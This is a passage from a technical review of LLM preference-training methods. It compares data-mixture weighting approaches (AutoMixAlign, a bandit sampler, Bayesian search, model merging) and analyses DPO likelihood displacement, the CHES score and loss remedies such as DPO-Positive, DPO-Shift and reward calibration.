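AutoMixAlign changes the loss as well as the shares. Corrado and colleagues tested the parts separately on the combination of all three goals. When they removed the clip, they subtracted only a constant from each pair's loss. This leaves the gradient unchanged, so the run was ordinary DPO with adaptive shares. The table arranges their results by loss and shares:

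| Loss | Shares | Reweighting | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Equal | 44.96 | 44.96 |
| Ordinary DPO | Adaptive | 52.61 | 51.42 |
| Clipped | Equal | 52.61 | 52.05 |
| Clipped | Fixed at the average of the learned shares | 54.09 | 50.70 |
| Clipped | Adaptive | 54.38 | 53.18 |

The ordinary run with equal shares is the same in both columns. Adding the clip to that run while keeping the shares equal raised the average by more than 7 points. Adaptive shares then added 1.8 points with reweighting and 1.1 with resampling. With the ordinary loss, size-proportional mixing scored 50.95, and adaptive shares beat it by only 1.7 points with reweighting and 0.5 with resampling.

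The clip seems to work mostly by preventing overfitting. Without it, the resampling version's loss on the coding pairs fell below the specialist's after half a pass over the data, and the model finished with a lower MBPP score than the SFT model. Training for fewer passes could probably provide some of the same benefit. The clip could also improve a hand-set mixture, so if a comparison uses it only with the automatic method, some of the gains attributed to automatic weighting may come from the clipped loss.

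The results with fixed weights conflict on whether the weights need to change during training. With reweighting, fixing them at their learned average lowered the score by just 0.3 points, which suggests that a person who guessed those weights would have done almost as well. With resampling, it lowered the score by 2.5 points. Corrado and colleagues conclude that adaptive weighting is critical, but they evaluated one model for each method, and differences of this size may be noise.

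The paper's own results give a rough idea of the noise. With equal shares and the clipped loss, the reweighting and resampling versions are almost the same algorithm, since both draw equally from every source and weight the pairs about equally. Their averages still differ by 0.56 points, and their AlpacaEval scores are 9.7 and 13.9. The 0.60-point gain on helpfulness and harmlessness is barely larger than that 0.56-point difference.

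### A bandit sampler that needs no specialists

In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) drop the specialists and use only the losses that training already produces. They treat the choice of source as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options and learns only the result of that pick. The options here are the sources, and the sampler looks for the one on which the model currently does worst.

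For each source k, the sampler keeps a moving average of recent losses, μ̂ₖ, and a discounted count of recent draws, Nₖ. It chooses the source with the largest value of

$$\hat\mu_k+2C\sqrt{\frac{2a\,\ln H}{N_k}},\qquad H=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

where C is the largest possible loss and a sets how much the sampler explores. At every step, the code multiplies each count by ρ, a discount factor slightly below 1, and then adds one to the count of the chosen source. If the sampler ignores a source for a while, its count shrinks and its bonus grows until the sampler tries it again. H is roughly the number of steps that the sampler remembers. The paper's theory sets it to the square root of the number of sources times the number of steps, or about 39 for three sources and 500 steps.

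The practical version adds a random element to the bonus so that one batch can mix sources. It also forces some equal sampling at the start, when the loss estimates are still noisy. The moving average matters because the worst source keeps changing, on average 31 times per 1,000 steps in the DPO runs.

The DPO test used the code, multilingual and STEM sections of HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, with 16,000 training samples. Zang and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out pairs, both for the worst of the three sources and on average:

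| Sampler | Qwen2.5-3B, worst source | Qwen2.5-3B, average | Llama-3.2-3B, worst source | Llama-3.2-3B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 76.76 | 80.53 | 73.79 | 81.06 |
| Fixed weights | 75.00 | 80.57 | 80.24 | 81.75 |
| Exp3, an older bandit method | 77.78 | 79.98 | 71.37 | 79.94 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 78.19 | 79.45 | 74.22 | 78.00 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 80.25 | 82.35 | 77.37 | 80.48 |
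| Discounted bandit | 79.33 | 81.59 | 77.42 | 81.88 |

The bandit sampler improved on uniform sampling for both models. It did slightly worse than the resampling version of AutoMixAlign on Qwen and about as well on Llama's worst source, but it did not need the specialist models. It took 21.94 seconds per step, compared with 21.90 for uniform sampling.

The fixed weights are the closest thing in the study to a hand-set mixture, although no person chose them. Zang and colleagues trained for 100 steps with uniform sampling, used the smoothed loss on each source as a rough substitute for a specialist's loss, and derived constant weights from these values. On Llama, the constant weights beat the bandit sampler by 2.8 points on the worst source and came within 0.13 points of it on average. On Qwen, they did worse than uniform sampling on the worst source. This baseline appears only in the appendix,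 not in the main results table. The team takes the mixed result as a sign that fixed mixtures need tuning for each model. That is a fair reading, but developers do this tuning by hand, and on Llama a crude version of it beat the bandit sampler on the worst source.

For Qwen, the team repeated uniform sampling and the bandit sampler with three random seeds. Uniform sampling's worst-source accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.65 points. The bandit sampler beat uniform sampling with all three seeds, by 2.57 points on average with a standard deviation of 1.04. The t-statistic is 4.28, just short of the 4.30 needed for significance at the 5% level with three pairs. The team reports no repeated runs for the fixed weights or for Llama, so the 2.8-point lead of the fixed weights is also uncertain.

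Two features of the design limit what a developer can conclude from the result. The sampler chooses sources by their plain loss, so it can keep drawing from a source with many wrong labels even when the model has nothing left to learn from it. The test also measures only ranking accuracy, which is a weak guide to the quality of the answers a model writes.

### Thomson's search for a mixture

Chen and colleagues instead searched over mixtures for Thomson's first DPO stage. They kept the shares constant within each run, evaluated the finished model on in-house tasks, and used a statistical model to choose the next mixtures to try based on the results. This is close to hand-tuning, where a person makes those choices.

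The statistical model, a Gaussian process, predicts the score of an untried mixture from the scores of similar ones and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. An acquisition function then picks experiments with a high predicted score or a large uncertainty, taking into account how much compute each one needs. The team adapted the procedure from a method called ADMIRE-BayesOpt, which can combine evidence from models of different sizes.

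The search had three phases. In the first, the team randomly sampled mixtures around one that people had specified, rejected those too similar to each other, and trained a smaller model on each of the rest. In the second, the program chose both the mixtures and the model size for each batch of experiments. In the third, it used only the target model and refined the most promising mixtures. The search improved on the mixture that people had specified.

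Chen and colleagues report that the final mixture scored 0.70 on their objective, compared with 0.20 for the human-optimised mixture. Many automatic methods choose the mixture on a small model to save compute, but here, without further search, the smaller model's best mixture would have done worse on the target model than the human-optimised one.

The rise from 0.20 to 0.70 looks enormous, but the objective is a geometric mean of the scores s on Q tasks:

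$$f=\left(\prod_{q=1}^{Q}s_q\right)^{1/Q},\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_q}=\frac{f}{Q\,s_q}$$

The derivative shows that a small gain on a task with a score of 0.1 counts eight times as much as the same gain on a task with a score of 0.8. Chen and colleagues wanted this effect because the reinforcement learning that follows DPO can only build on abilities the model already has. But it also lets one very low score keep the whole objective low.

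Suppose four of five tasks score 0.8 under both mixtures. If the fifth rises from 0.0008 to 0.41, the geometric mean rises from 0.20 to 0.70, while the arithmetic mean rises only from 0.64 to 0.72. Scores this close to zero are possible here because the team standardised the scores and then added a constant to keep them positive. The size of the increase also depends on that constant. If 1 were added to every score in the example, the geometric mean would rise only from 1.60 to 1.71. The published figures therefore show that the learned mixture was better on the chosen objective, but not how much the model improved.

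The arithmetic mean is easier to interpret than the geometric mean, and the learned mixture also had the highest arithmetic mean over all the validation tasks, including some that the search had not used. This is good evidence that the search did more than exploit the geometric mean, although Chen and colleagues plot the result without stating the size of the gain.

The chosen mixture still involved trade-offs. After the DPO stage, scores on general tests rose by 9.1% for multilingual tasks, 5.1% for reasoning and 4.5% for safety and values, but fell by 2.9% for coding and 3.3% for writing. In the target field, summarisation improved by 5.6%. These changes measure the effect of the whole DPO stage, so the human-optimised mixture might have caused similar or larger losses in coding and writing.

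Thomson provides the most relevant comparison of the three, but doesn't report how many runs or how much compute went into either mixture. If people tried five mixtures and the program tried fifty, the program's advantage may have come from the extra attempts. The held-out tasks only partly correct for this.

### Merging models instead of mixing data

A developer can avoid choosing shares for the training data by training a specialist model on each source and averaging the models' parameters. Corrado and colleagues used this method with equal weights as a baseline, and it beat both fixed rules in two of the three combinations. Merging doesn't require training a generalist, so it takes about half as much training as AutoMixAlign.

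The developer still has to choose the weights of the average, but each new choice costs only an evaluation. For helpfulness and coding, the team tried three:

| Weight on the chat specialist | Weight on the coding specialist | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MBPP | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 37.15 | 8.48 | 50.36 | 54.88 | 37.72 |
| 50% | 50% | 42.14 | 11.51 | 48.56 | 55.49 | 39.43 |
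| 75% | 25% | 44.73 | 17.56 | 48.20 | 51.22 | 40.43 |

The last of these scored higher than the resampling version of AutoMixAlign (40.19) but lower than the reweighting version (41.75), and it scored lower than the SFT model on MBPP. In the test of helpfulness and harmlessness, raising the weight of the helpfulness specialist from 50% to 75% improved both helpfulness scores but cut the share of non-toxic answers from almost 100% to 78%. Abilities do not always change smoothly between two sets of parameters, so a merged model needs a full evaluation.

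If two goals conflict within the same pairs, the developer can also settle the conflict in the labels, as Xu and colleagues did when they put safety before helpfulness in SafeRLHF. The developer then doesn't need to weight safety and helpfulness as separate sources, but every pair must have a label for each goal. This method therefore can't balance a coding dataset against a chat dataset that has no coding labels.

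In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use model merging to choose the data shares for an ordinary training run on mixed data. They apply this to mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers use selected data to strengthen skills such as mathematics. Starting from one base model, they train an expert on each type of data for a short time at a constant learning rate, then merge the experts in 40 different proportions. They evaluate the merged models and fit a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the proportions. The proportions with the best predicted scores become the data shares in the full run.

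The reason this can work is that a short run moves the parameters roughly in a straight line. With learning rate η, T steps and a starting gradient gₖ for source k, the expert moves by about −ηTgₖ. Merging the experts with weights λₖ gives the first expression below, and training on a mixture with the same shares gives the second:

$$\sum_k\lambda_k(-\eta T g_k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\eta T\sum_k\lambda_k g_k$$

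Merging models and training on a mixture give identical results until training on one source changes the gradient of another, an effect that grows with the square of ηT. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on nine mixtures of mathematics and coding data. The scores differed by a fairly constant amount, but they reported rank correlations above 0.9 between the two methods' rankings of the mixtures.

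The Zephyr 7B results suggest caution about using the same shortcut for DPO. With all three goals, an equal merge of the specialists scored 52.2 on MBPP, while training with equal shares scored 27.7. The merge was 6.5 points better on average with all three goals but 2.7 points worse for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the offset between merging and mixing was not constant. Corrado and colleagues trained their specialists for three passes, which may be far too long for the straight-line argument to hold. A DPO gradient also shrinks as the margins grow, so it changes even with only one source. A developer trying this should use very short specialist runs and check the predicted ranking against several real mixtures.

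### What a fair test needs

MergeMix also provides a useful model for comparing the compute required by automatic and manual weighting. Wang and colleagues assume that manual tuning would train ten candidate mixtures on 200 billion tokens each, or 2 trillion in total. Their own search trained four experts on 5 billion tokens each, or 20 billion in total. They report that the resulting mixtures match or exceed those from extensive manual tuning, with a search that uses a hundredth of the training tokens. Their estimate treats the compute needed to evaluate merged models as negligible. Still, unlike the DPO studies, it specifies how many mixtures manual tuning would try and how much training they would require.

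A fair test can either give both methods the same budget and compare the scores, or set a target score and compare the budgets. In both cases, the count should include specialists, runs on small models, failed runs and evaluation. For an example with five sources, take the earlier estimate of 40 GPU-hours per full run and allow each method 15 runs for its search, or 600 GPU-hours:

| Method | Possible use of the 15 search runs |
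|---|---|
| Manual tuning | Five single-source runs, one pooled run, five with one source removed, four with adjusted shares |
| AutoMixAlign | The equivalent of one run for all the specialists, then 14 generalists with different settings |
| Bandit sampler | 15 runs with different discount factors and exploration settings |
| Search as for Thomson | Ten runs on the target model and 50 on a model that costs a tenth as much |

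The results after two or three runs are also worth recording, since a small team may never do more. Automatic methods may have their greatest advantage at that stage, because a person tuning by hand has learned little about the sources.

Both methods should start from the same prior information. A developer normally knows which public mixtures have worked, and Thomson's search also began near a mixture that people had specified. If the automatic method starts from equal shares while the person starts from a tested mixture, the comparison partly measures the value of that mixture.

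The learning rate should be tuned separately for each method, within that method's budget, because changing it can reverse the ranking of two mixtures. Improvements to the loss, such as AutoMixAlign's clip, should also be available when training on the manual mixture. Training a model with the shares fixed at the automatic method's averages is also worthwhile, because it tests whether changing them during the run improves the result.

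The automatic method and the person tuning by hand should also be optimising for the same measure. AutoMixAlign minimises the largest excess loss, but Corrado and colleagues mainly compare average benchmark scores, whereas Zang and colleagues give priority to the worst source. A person who tunes for the average may accept weak results on one source that a minimax method would aim to improve. The experimenters should therefore choose the final measure and tell the person tuning by hand before the search begins.

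Testing on unseen tasks matters even more here than in ordinary tuning, because the methods can overfit to different things. Thomson's search and people tuning by hand both choose mixtures by their scores on validation tasks, which gives them an advantage on those tasks. AutoMixAlign and the bandit sampler set their weights from training losses, so they gain no such advantage unless the developer tunes their settings on benchmarks. The comparison is therefore fair only on tasks that neither side has used.

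After the search, both methods need several final runs with matched random seeds. If the difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of 1.04 points, as in the HelpSteer3 test, five pairs of runs are enough to make a true difference of 1 point about twice its standard error, and a difference of 0.6 points requires 13. These counts are only a guide because benchmark averages may vary more or less than accuracy on held-out preference pairs.

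To check whether a search was lucky, the experimenters need to repeat the whole search, not just the final run. An automatic search can start again with a new seed, but a person who has already tuned the mixture remembers the answer. The experimenters could ask several developers to tune it independently, or write the manual procedure as fixed rules that a program can repeat as often as the automatic search. One rule might be to move ten percentage points to the source whose removal did the most harm. Such rules would leave out some of a good developer's judgment, so at least one experienced person should also tune the mixture freely within the same budget.

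## When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose again that β is 0.1 and that the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −52. After training, the policy gives them −53 and −62. The log-ratios are −3 and −10, so the margin is 0.1 × (−3 + 10) = 0.7 and the loss is 0.403. This is lower than the loss of 0.474 in the earlier example, where the chosen answer became more likely. Here the chosen answer is about 20 times less likely than before training, and the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely.

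In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers.

### Why the chosen answer can fall

The DPO gradient pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down with equal strength, so it may seem odd that both can fall. The reason is that both answers depend on the same parameters, and an update that lowers one also moves the other. Write s_w and s_l for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that for very small steps on one pair, DPO changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

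$$\text{chosen: }\;\|s_w\|^2-\langle s_w,s_l\rangle,\qquad \text{rejected: }\;\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\|s_l\|^2$$

The inner product ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ measures how much the two gradients overlap. Suppose s_w has length 3, s_l has length 5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The inner product is then 12, so the log-probability of the chosen answer changes by 9 − 12 = −3 and that of the rejected answer by 12 − 25 = −13. Both fall, and the gap between them grows by 10.

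The chosen answer becomes less likely only if the rejected answer has the longer gradient and the two gradients point in similar directions, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Similar directions are common. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a positive inner product between the gradients for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs, measured on a Llama 3 8B model after SFT.

### Where the probability goes

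The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so when some fall, others must rise. In the example, the exact chosen answer started with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so losing nearly all of it hardly matters in itself. The concern is that the policy may also have become less likely to write similar answers.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. If the chosen answer recommends `git reset --soft`, displacement is benign when probability moves to the same advice in different words, but catastrophic when it moves to a command that deletes the user's edits. In mathematics, almost any displacement is catastrophic because few answers are correct.

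Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in the simplest possible setting, with one prompt and answers of a single token. Each prompt asked the model whether it would make a certain statement. After a short SFT stage, they trained on one randomly chosen prompt for 100 DPO steps with β = 0.1, and repeated this with up to ten prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs, with notable tokens that gained:

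| Model | Chosen over rejected | Fall in chosen token | Gains with a similar meaning | Gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | yes | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No, with a leading space | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | yes | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes | – |
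| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The largest fall in the table is harmless. The probability of Llama's "Yes" fell almost to zero, but it moved to other spellings of the same word. The size of a fall is therefore a poor indicator of whether it does harm.

The harmful shifts were also less uniform than the table suggests. Training OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never" had raised the probability of "Yes" by an average of 0.40 after five steps, in all eight runs with a stable loss. By step 25, however, almost all the probability had moved to a lower-case "no". With Gemma, the probability of the chosen "No" had risen by 0.82 by step 5, and "yes" or "Yeah" was among the top gainers in only a few of the ten runs. The reversal of meaning was therefore large only in OLMo, and it did not last. It could still matter in practice, because an ordinary run with one pass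 over the data trains on each pair only once and may end before the later, harmless stage.

### Similar answers and the CHES score

To choose the next token, a language model turns the prompt and the text so far into a vector called a hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and a token scores highly if its vector points in the same direction as the hidden embedding. In the one-token experiment, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also raises the scores of any other tokens whose vectors point in that direction.

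Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, with "Yes" at (2, 0), "No" at (−2, 0) and "Never" at (−3, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, −1). Moving the hidden embedding by this amount raises the score of "Yes" by 2, lowers that of "No" by 2 and lowers that of "Never" by 4. "No" gains relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but only the score of "Yes" rises. The subtraction cancels the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share, and the remainder happens to point towards "Yes".

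Training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which pushes "No" back up, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. In all six cases in the table, the part of the difference perpendicular to the chosen token's vector was longer than the part parallel to it. For Gemma's "No" and "Never", the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16.

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Write H_w for the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and H_l for the same sum over the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

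$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the chosen sum. The formula matches the earlier condition for the chosen answer's probability to fall, with the sign reversed and the gradients replaced by sums of hidden embeddings. If H_w is (3, 0) and H_l is (4, 3), the score is 12 − 9 = 3, which predicts that the probability will fall. If H_l is (0, 3) instead, the score is −9 and the probability should rise.

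The score is an approximation. Razin and colleagues derived it by treating each hidden embedding as a free parameter and studying infinitely small steps. The full expression multiplies each inner product by a coefficient between −2 and 2, but they set every coefficient to 1 because just over 69% were positive in real models.

The score nevertheless predicted displacement well. The team ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by score, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles and ran DPO on each group separately. For both models plotted, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the chosen answers gained probability in the group with the lowest scores and lost more probability as the group's score rose. Results were similar on a second dataset and with OLMo-1B. Computing the scores takes one pass through the data and no training, but the developer has to repeat it for each new model.

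Length affects the score strongly. More than 99% of the inner products between Llama's hidden embeddings were positive, so each extra token in the rejected answer tends to raise the score. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer. To avoid filtering by length, Razin and colleagues also define a normalised version that uses each answer's average hidden embedding instead of the sum.

### Earlier explanations

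Other researchers had already proposed several causes. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) suggested that a model might lack the capacity to fit many examples at once. This cannot be the whole cause, because the effect also occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single example. Training on more examples can still make the effect worse, most obviously if the chosen answer to one prompt is the rejected answer to another.

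The harmful pairs are those whose answers differ in wording but produce similar hidden embeddings, such as two polite refusals. Pal and colleagues (2024) instead blamed pairs whose answers differ by only a few characters. Yang and colleagues quote one from UltraFeedback in which the chosen answer says that Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler, and the rejected one omits "the protagonist". But when Razin and colleagues grouped pairs by how many edits separated the answers, the grouping did not predict displacement. If the two answers are identical, as in another of the UltraFeedback examples, the pair has a CHES score of zero and no effect, because the gradients cancel.

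A 2024 paper by Rafailov and others suggested a third cause, the SFT stage before DPO. If SFT has just taught the model to copy the chosen answers, their probability starts unusually high and has room to drop. The one-token experiments without SFT give this mixed support. Without SFT, OLMo's probability of "Yes" fell by only 0.15 instead of 0.69, but Gemma's fell by 0.58 instead of 0.22, and Llama's fell from 0.94 to 0.10. SFT can change the size of the effect but is not necessary for it. The effect can also occur without the DPO loss. Training OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never" with IPO cut the probability of "No" from 0.88 to 0.01. IPO limits the margin between the two answers but does not prevent both from becoming less likely.

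Ren and Sutherland (2024) proposed a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the rejected answer's probability shifts that probability to answers that are already likely. They studied a model whose hidden embeddings stay fixed. Razin and colleagues prove that in such a model, with one prompt and one-token answers, the chosen answer's probability can never fall. The movement of the hidden embeddings is therefore an essential part of explaining why it falls in practice.

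### The refusal experiment

The most worrying result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train two models to refuse more dangerous requests, though both already refused most of them. For each of about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, they sampled two answers from the model being trained. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

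After one pass of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training had no other goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, and the overall probability of refusing fell too. Training only on pairs of refusals reduced the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals. Using the model's own answers did not prevent this drop and may have contributed to it, because a model that usually refuses will often produce two refusals.

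The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the usual value for models of this size. Razin and colleagues had chosen the highest rate at which the loss still fell, so a lower rate might have done less damage. They also trained on human-labelled pairs from SORRY-Bench, each of which paired a refusal with a non-refusal. The chosen answers became more likely, and the refusal rate did not drop. However, that run used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, so the two runs differed in both data and learning rate.

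Filtering is a cleaner test because it used the higher rate. The team kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores, about 18 pairs, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more brought the problem back. A random set of 18 pairs would be a useful control, since such a short run has less opportunity to do harm.

In this experiment, pairs with two answers of the same type tended to have the highest scores. A developer with safety labels could therefore get much of the benefit by removing those pairs, without computing embeddings. In the SafeRLHF experiment described earlier, removing such pairs also made the model safer, though much less helpful.

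### Changing the loss

Most other remedies push the chosen answer up harder than they push the rejected one down. Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\lambda\max\left(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

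The pair from the start of this section has log-ratios of −3 and −10. With λ set to 5, the penalty is 15, so the expression inside the square brackets drops from 7 to −8 and the loss rises from 0.403 to 1.17. While the penalty is active, the loss pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up 1 + λ = 6 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected answer's down. Once the chosen answer is back at its starting probability, the loss is ordinary DPO again.

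A simpler option is to add an SFT term, −λ log π(y_w|x), to the DPO loss. Yang and colleagues instead multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor f slightly below 1. This is their DPO-Shift loss:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-f\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad 0<f<1$$

Chen, Wu and colleagues adjust the balance automatically. They show that when the two gradients point in similar directions, the chosen answer rises and the rejected one falls only if the ratio of the two pushes lies between two limits:

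$$\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}\;<\;\frac{\text{push on chosen}}{\text{push on rejected}}\;<\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}$$

Here ρ is the cosine between the gradients. Below the range both answers fall, and above it both rise. With gradient lengths of 3 and 5 and a cosine of 0.8, the limits are 1.33 and 2.08. Their method, reward calibration, estimates the gradient lengths during training and rescales the pushes so that the ratio equals ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The table applies each remedy to this example, with changes relative to an ordinary DPO push of 1:

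| Loss | Push on chosen | Push on rejected | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | −3 | −13 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | −2.4 | −11.8 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +3 | −0.5 |
| SFT term, λ = 0.1, at the start with β = 0.1 | 3 | 1 | +15 | +11 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5, penalty active | 6 | 1 | +42 | +47 |
| Reward calibration | 1.29 | 0.77 | +2.3 | −3.9 |

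A strong correction can overshoot and make the rejected answer more likely along with the chosen one. With DPO-Positive, this stops when the penalty reaches zero. The SFT term remains active, and its share of the update grows as the DPO gradient shrinks. At a margin of 2, the update weights the chosen answer more than nine times as heavily as the rejected one, so the model is mostly learning to imitate the chosen answers. This makes the SFT term a poor choice for delta learning data, where the chosen answers may be no better than the model's own.

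### How well the remedies work

In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by CHES score raised the refusal rate more. The SFT term adds almost no computation, because the code already computes the log-probability it uses. The team had to tune its coefficient, which worked best at 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. Filtering needs no change to the loss, but it discarded at least 85% of the data, and Razin and colleagues leave open whether it helps with general instruction following. Like the filters described earlier, it would also change the proportions of a data mixture.

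Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B on UltraFeedback with 16 versions of DPO-Shift, some with a constant f and others with an f that changed during the run. The table gives a selection of MT-Bench scores, on a scale of 1 to 10:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
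| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Seven of the 16 versions beat DPO on Llama, and three did on Qwen. The best were ahead by about 0.2 points, which could easily be luck after so many attempts. Small values of f clearly did worse than DPO. They kept the chosen answers likely but made the policy worse at distinguishing them from the rejected ones. Setting f above 1 is dangerous because at 1.05, Llama soon began writing unreadable text.

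DPO-Shift kept the chosen answers more likely than DPO did, as intended. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means that the model assigns the text's tokens a higher probability on average. On the test set's chosen answers, perplexity was 4.5 after DPO-Shift with f = 0.95 and 19.0 after DPO. Yet MT-Bench scores at this setting were no better than DPO's on either model. Yang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift usually won direct comparisons when f was close to 1, but they asked the judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favours their method.

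On Mistral-7B, reward calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. The uncalibrated result looks like a failed run or a faulty evaluation. The uncalibrated model scored 22.7% on the ARC science questions, which is worse than guessing, since most of them have four options. Yet it solved 37.6% of grade-school mathematics problems, about as many as the other models. SimPO reached 36.4 without calibration. On Qwen2.5-7B, calibration raised DPO's average only from 44.8 to 45.3, and some individual scores have standard errors of about 3 points.

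The evidence from open-ended answers is more encouraging. With Pythia-2.8B, the calibrated DPO model had a length-adjusted win rate of 71% against the uncalibrated one on AlpacaEval. Calibration also adds little training time because it estimates the gradient lengths from only the last layer or the last adapter. Training Mistral-7B with adapters took 11.4 hours instead of 11, and full training of a 410-million-parameter model took 59 minutes instead of 50. Chen, Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration mostly helps runs that are already unstable.

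### Displacement without a loss of safety

In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) found that displacement need not make a model less safe. They fine-tuned base models from eight families on general instructions and then on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. On Gemma 2, DPO and a safety variant called SafeDPO both made the preferred answers much less likely. Across the models, however, both methods were among the best at resisting harmful requests, though they also lowered answer quality and led to more refusals of harmless requests.

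The data differed from those in the refusal experiment, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Many of the SORRY-Bench pairs contrasted two refusals, so DPO made refusals in general less likely. SafeRLHF pairs often contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one, so training on them clearly favours safety. The rise in unnecessary refusals suggests that some of the probability lost by the preferred answers went to refusals that were safe but less useful. If so, testing only harmful requests would not have revealed the damage.

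Suan, the method they propose, combines a preference loss with a separate pull towards the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}+\tau\right)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The first part compares the policy's probabilities, without the reference model, and has almost no effect once the chosen answer is much more likely than the rejected one. The second part pulls each answer back towards its starting probability, with a strength of at most β/2. For the pair at −53 and −62, with τ = 1, the first part has a weight of 0.00005, so the second part would push both answers back up. DPO would still widen the margin, with a weight of 0.33 before multiplying by β.

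On Gemma 2, Suan avoided the strong displacement seen with DPO. Across the models, it came close to DPO's safety while keeping quality high and unnecessary refusals low. Cherednichenko and Klypa credit the pull towards the reference model, but Suan also changes which pairs receive the most weight. They also tuned Suan's settings while leaving the other methods at their published defaults. When they tested different β values, DPO's answers at β = 0.01 were so poor that its safety score was meaningless, since nonsense contains no dangerous instructions.

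### How to tell whether a fall is harmful

A moderate fall in the chosen answer's probability is often harmless if many different answers would be acceptable, as with a request for advice or a story. Razin and colleagues take DPO's good record in general instruction following as a sign that displacement is usually benign there. A fall is also less surprising if the model has just had SFT on the same chosen answers. It is more worrying if few answers are correct, or if the chosen and rejected answers share the property that training should strengthen.

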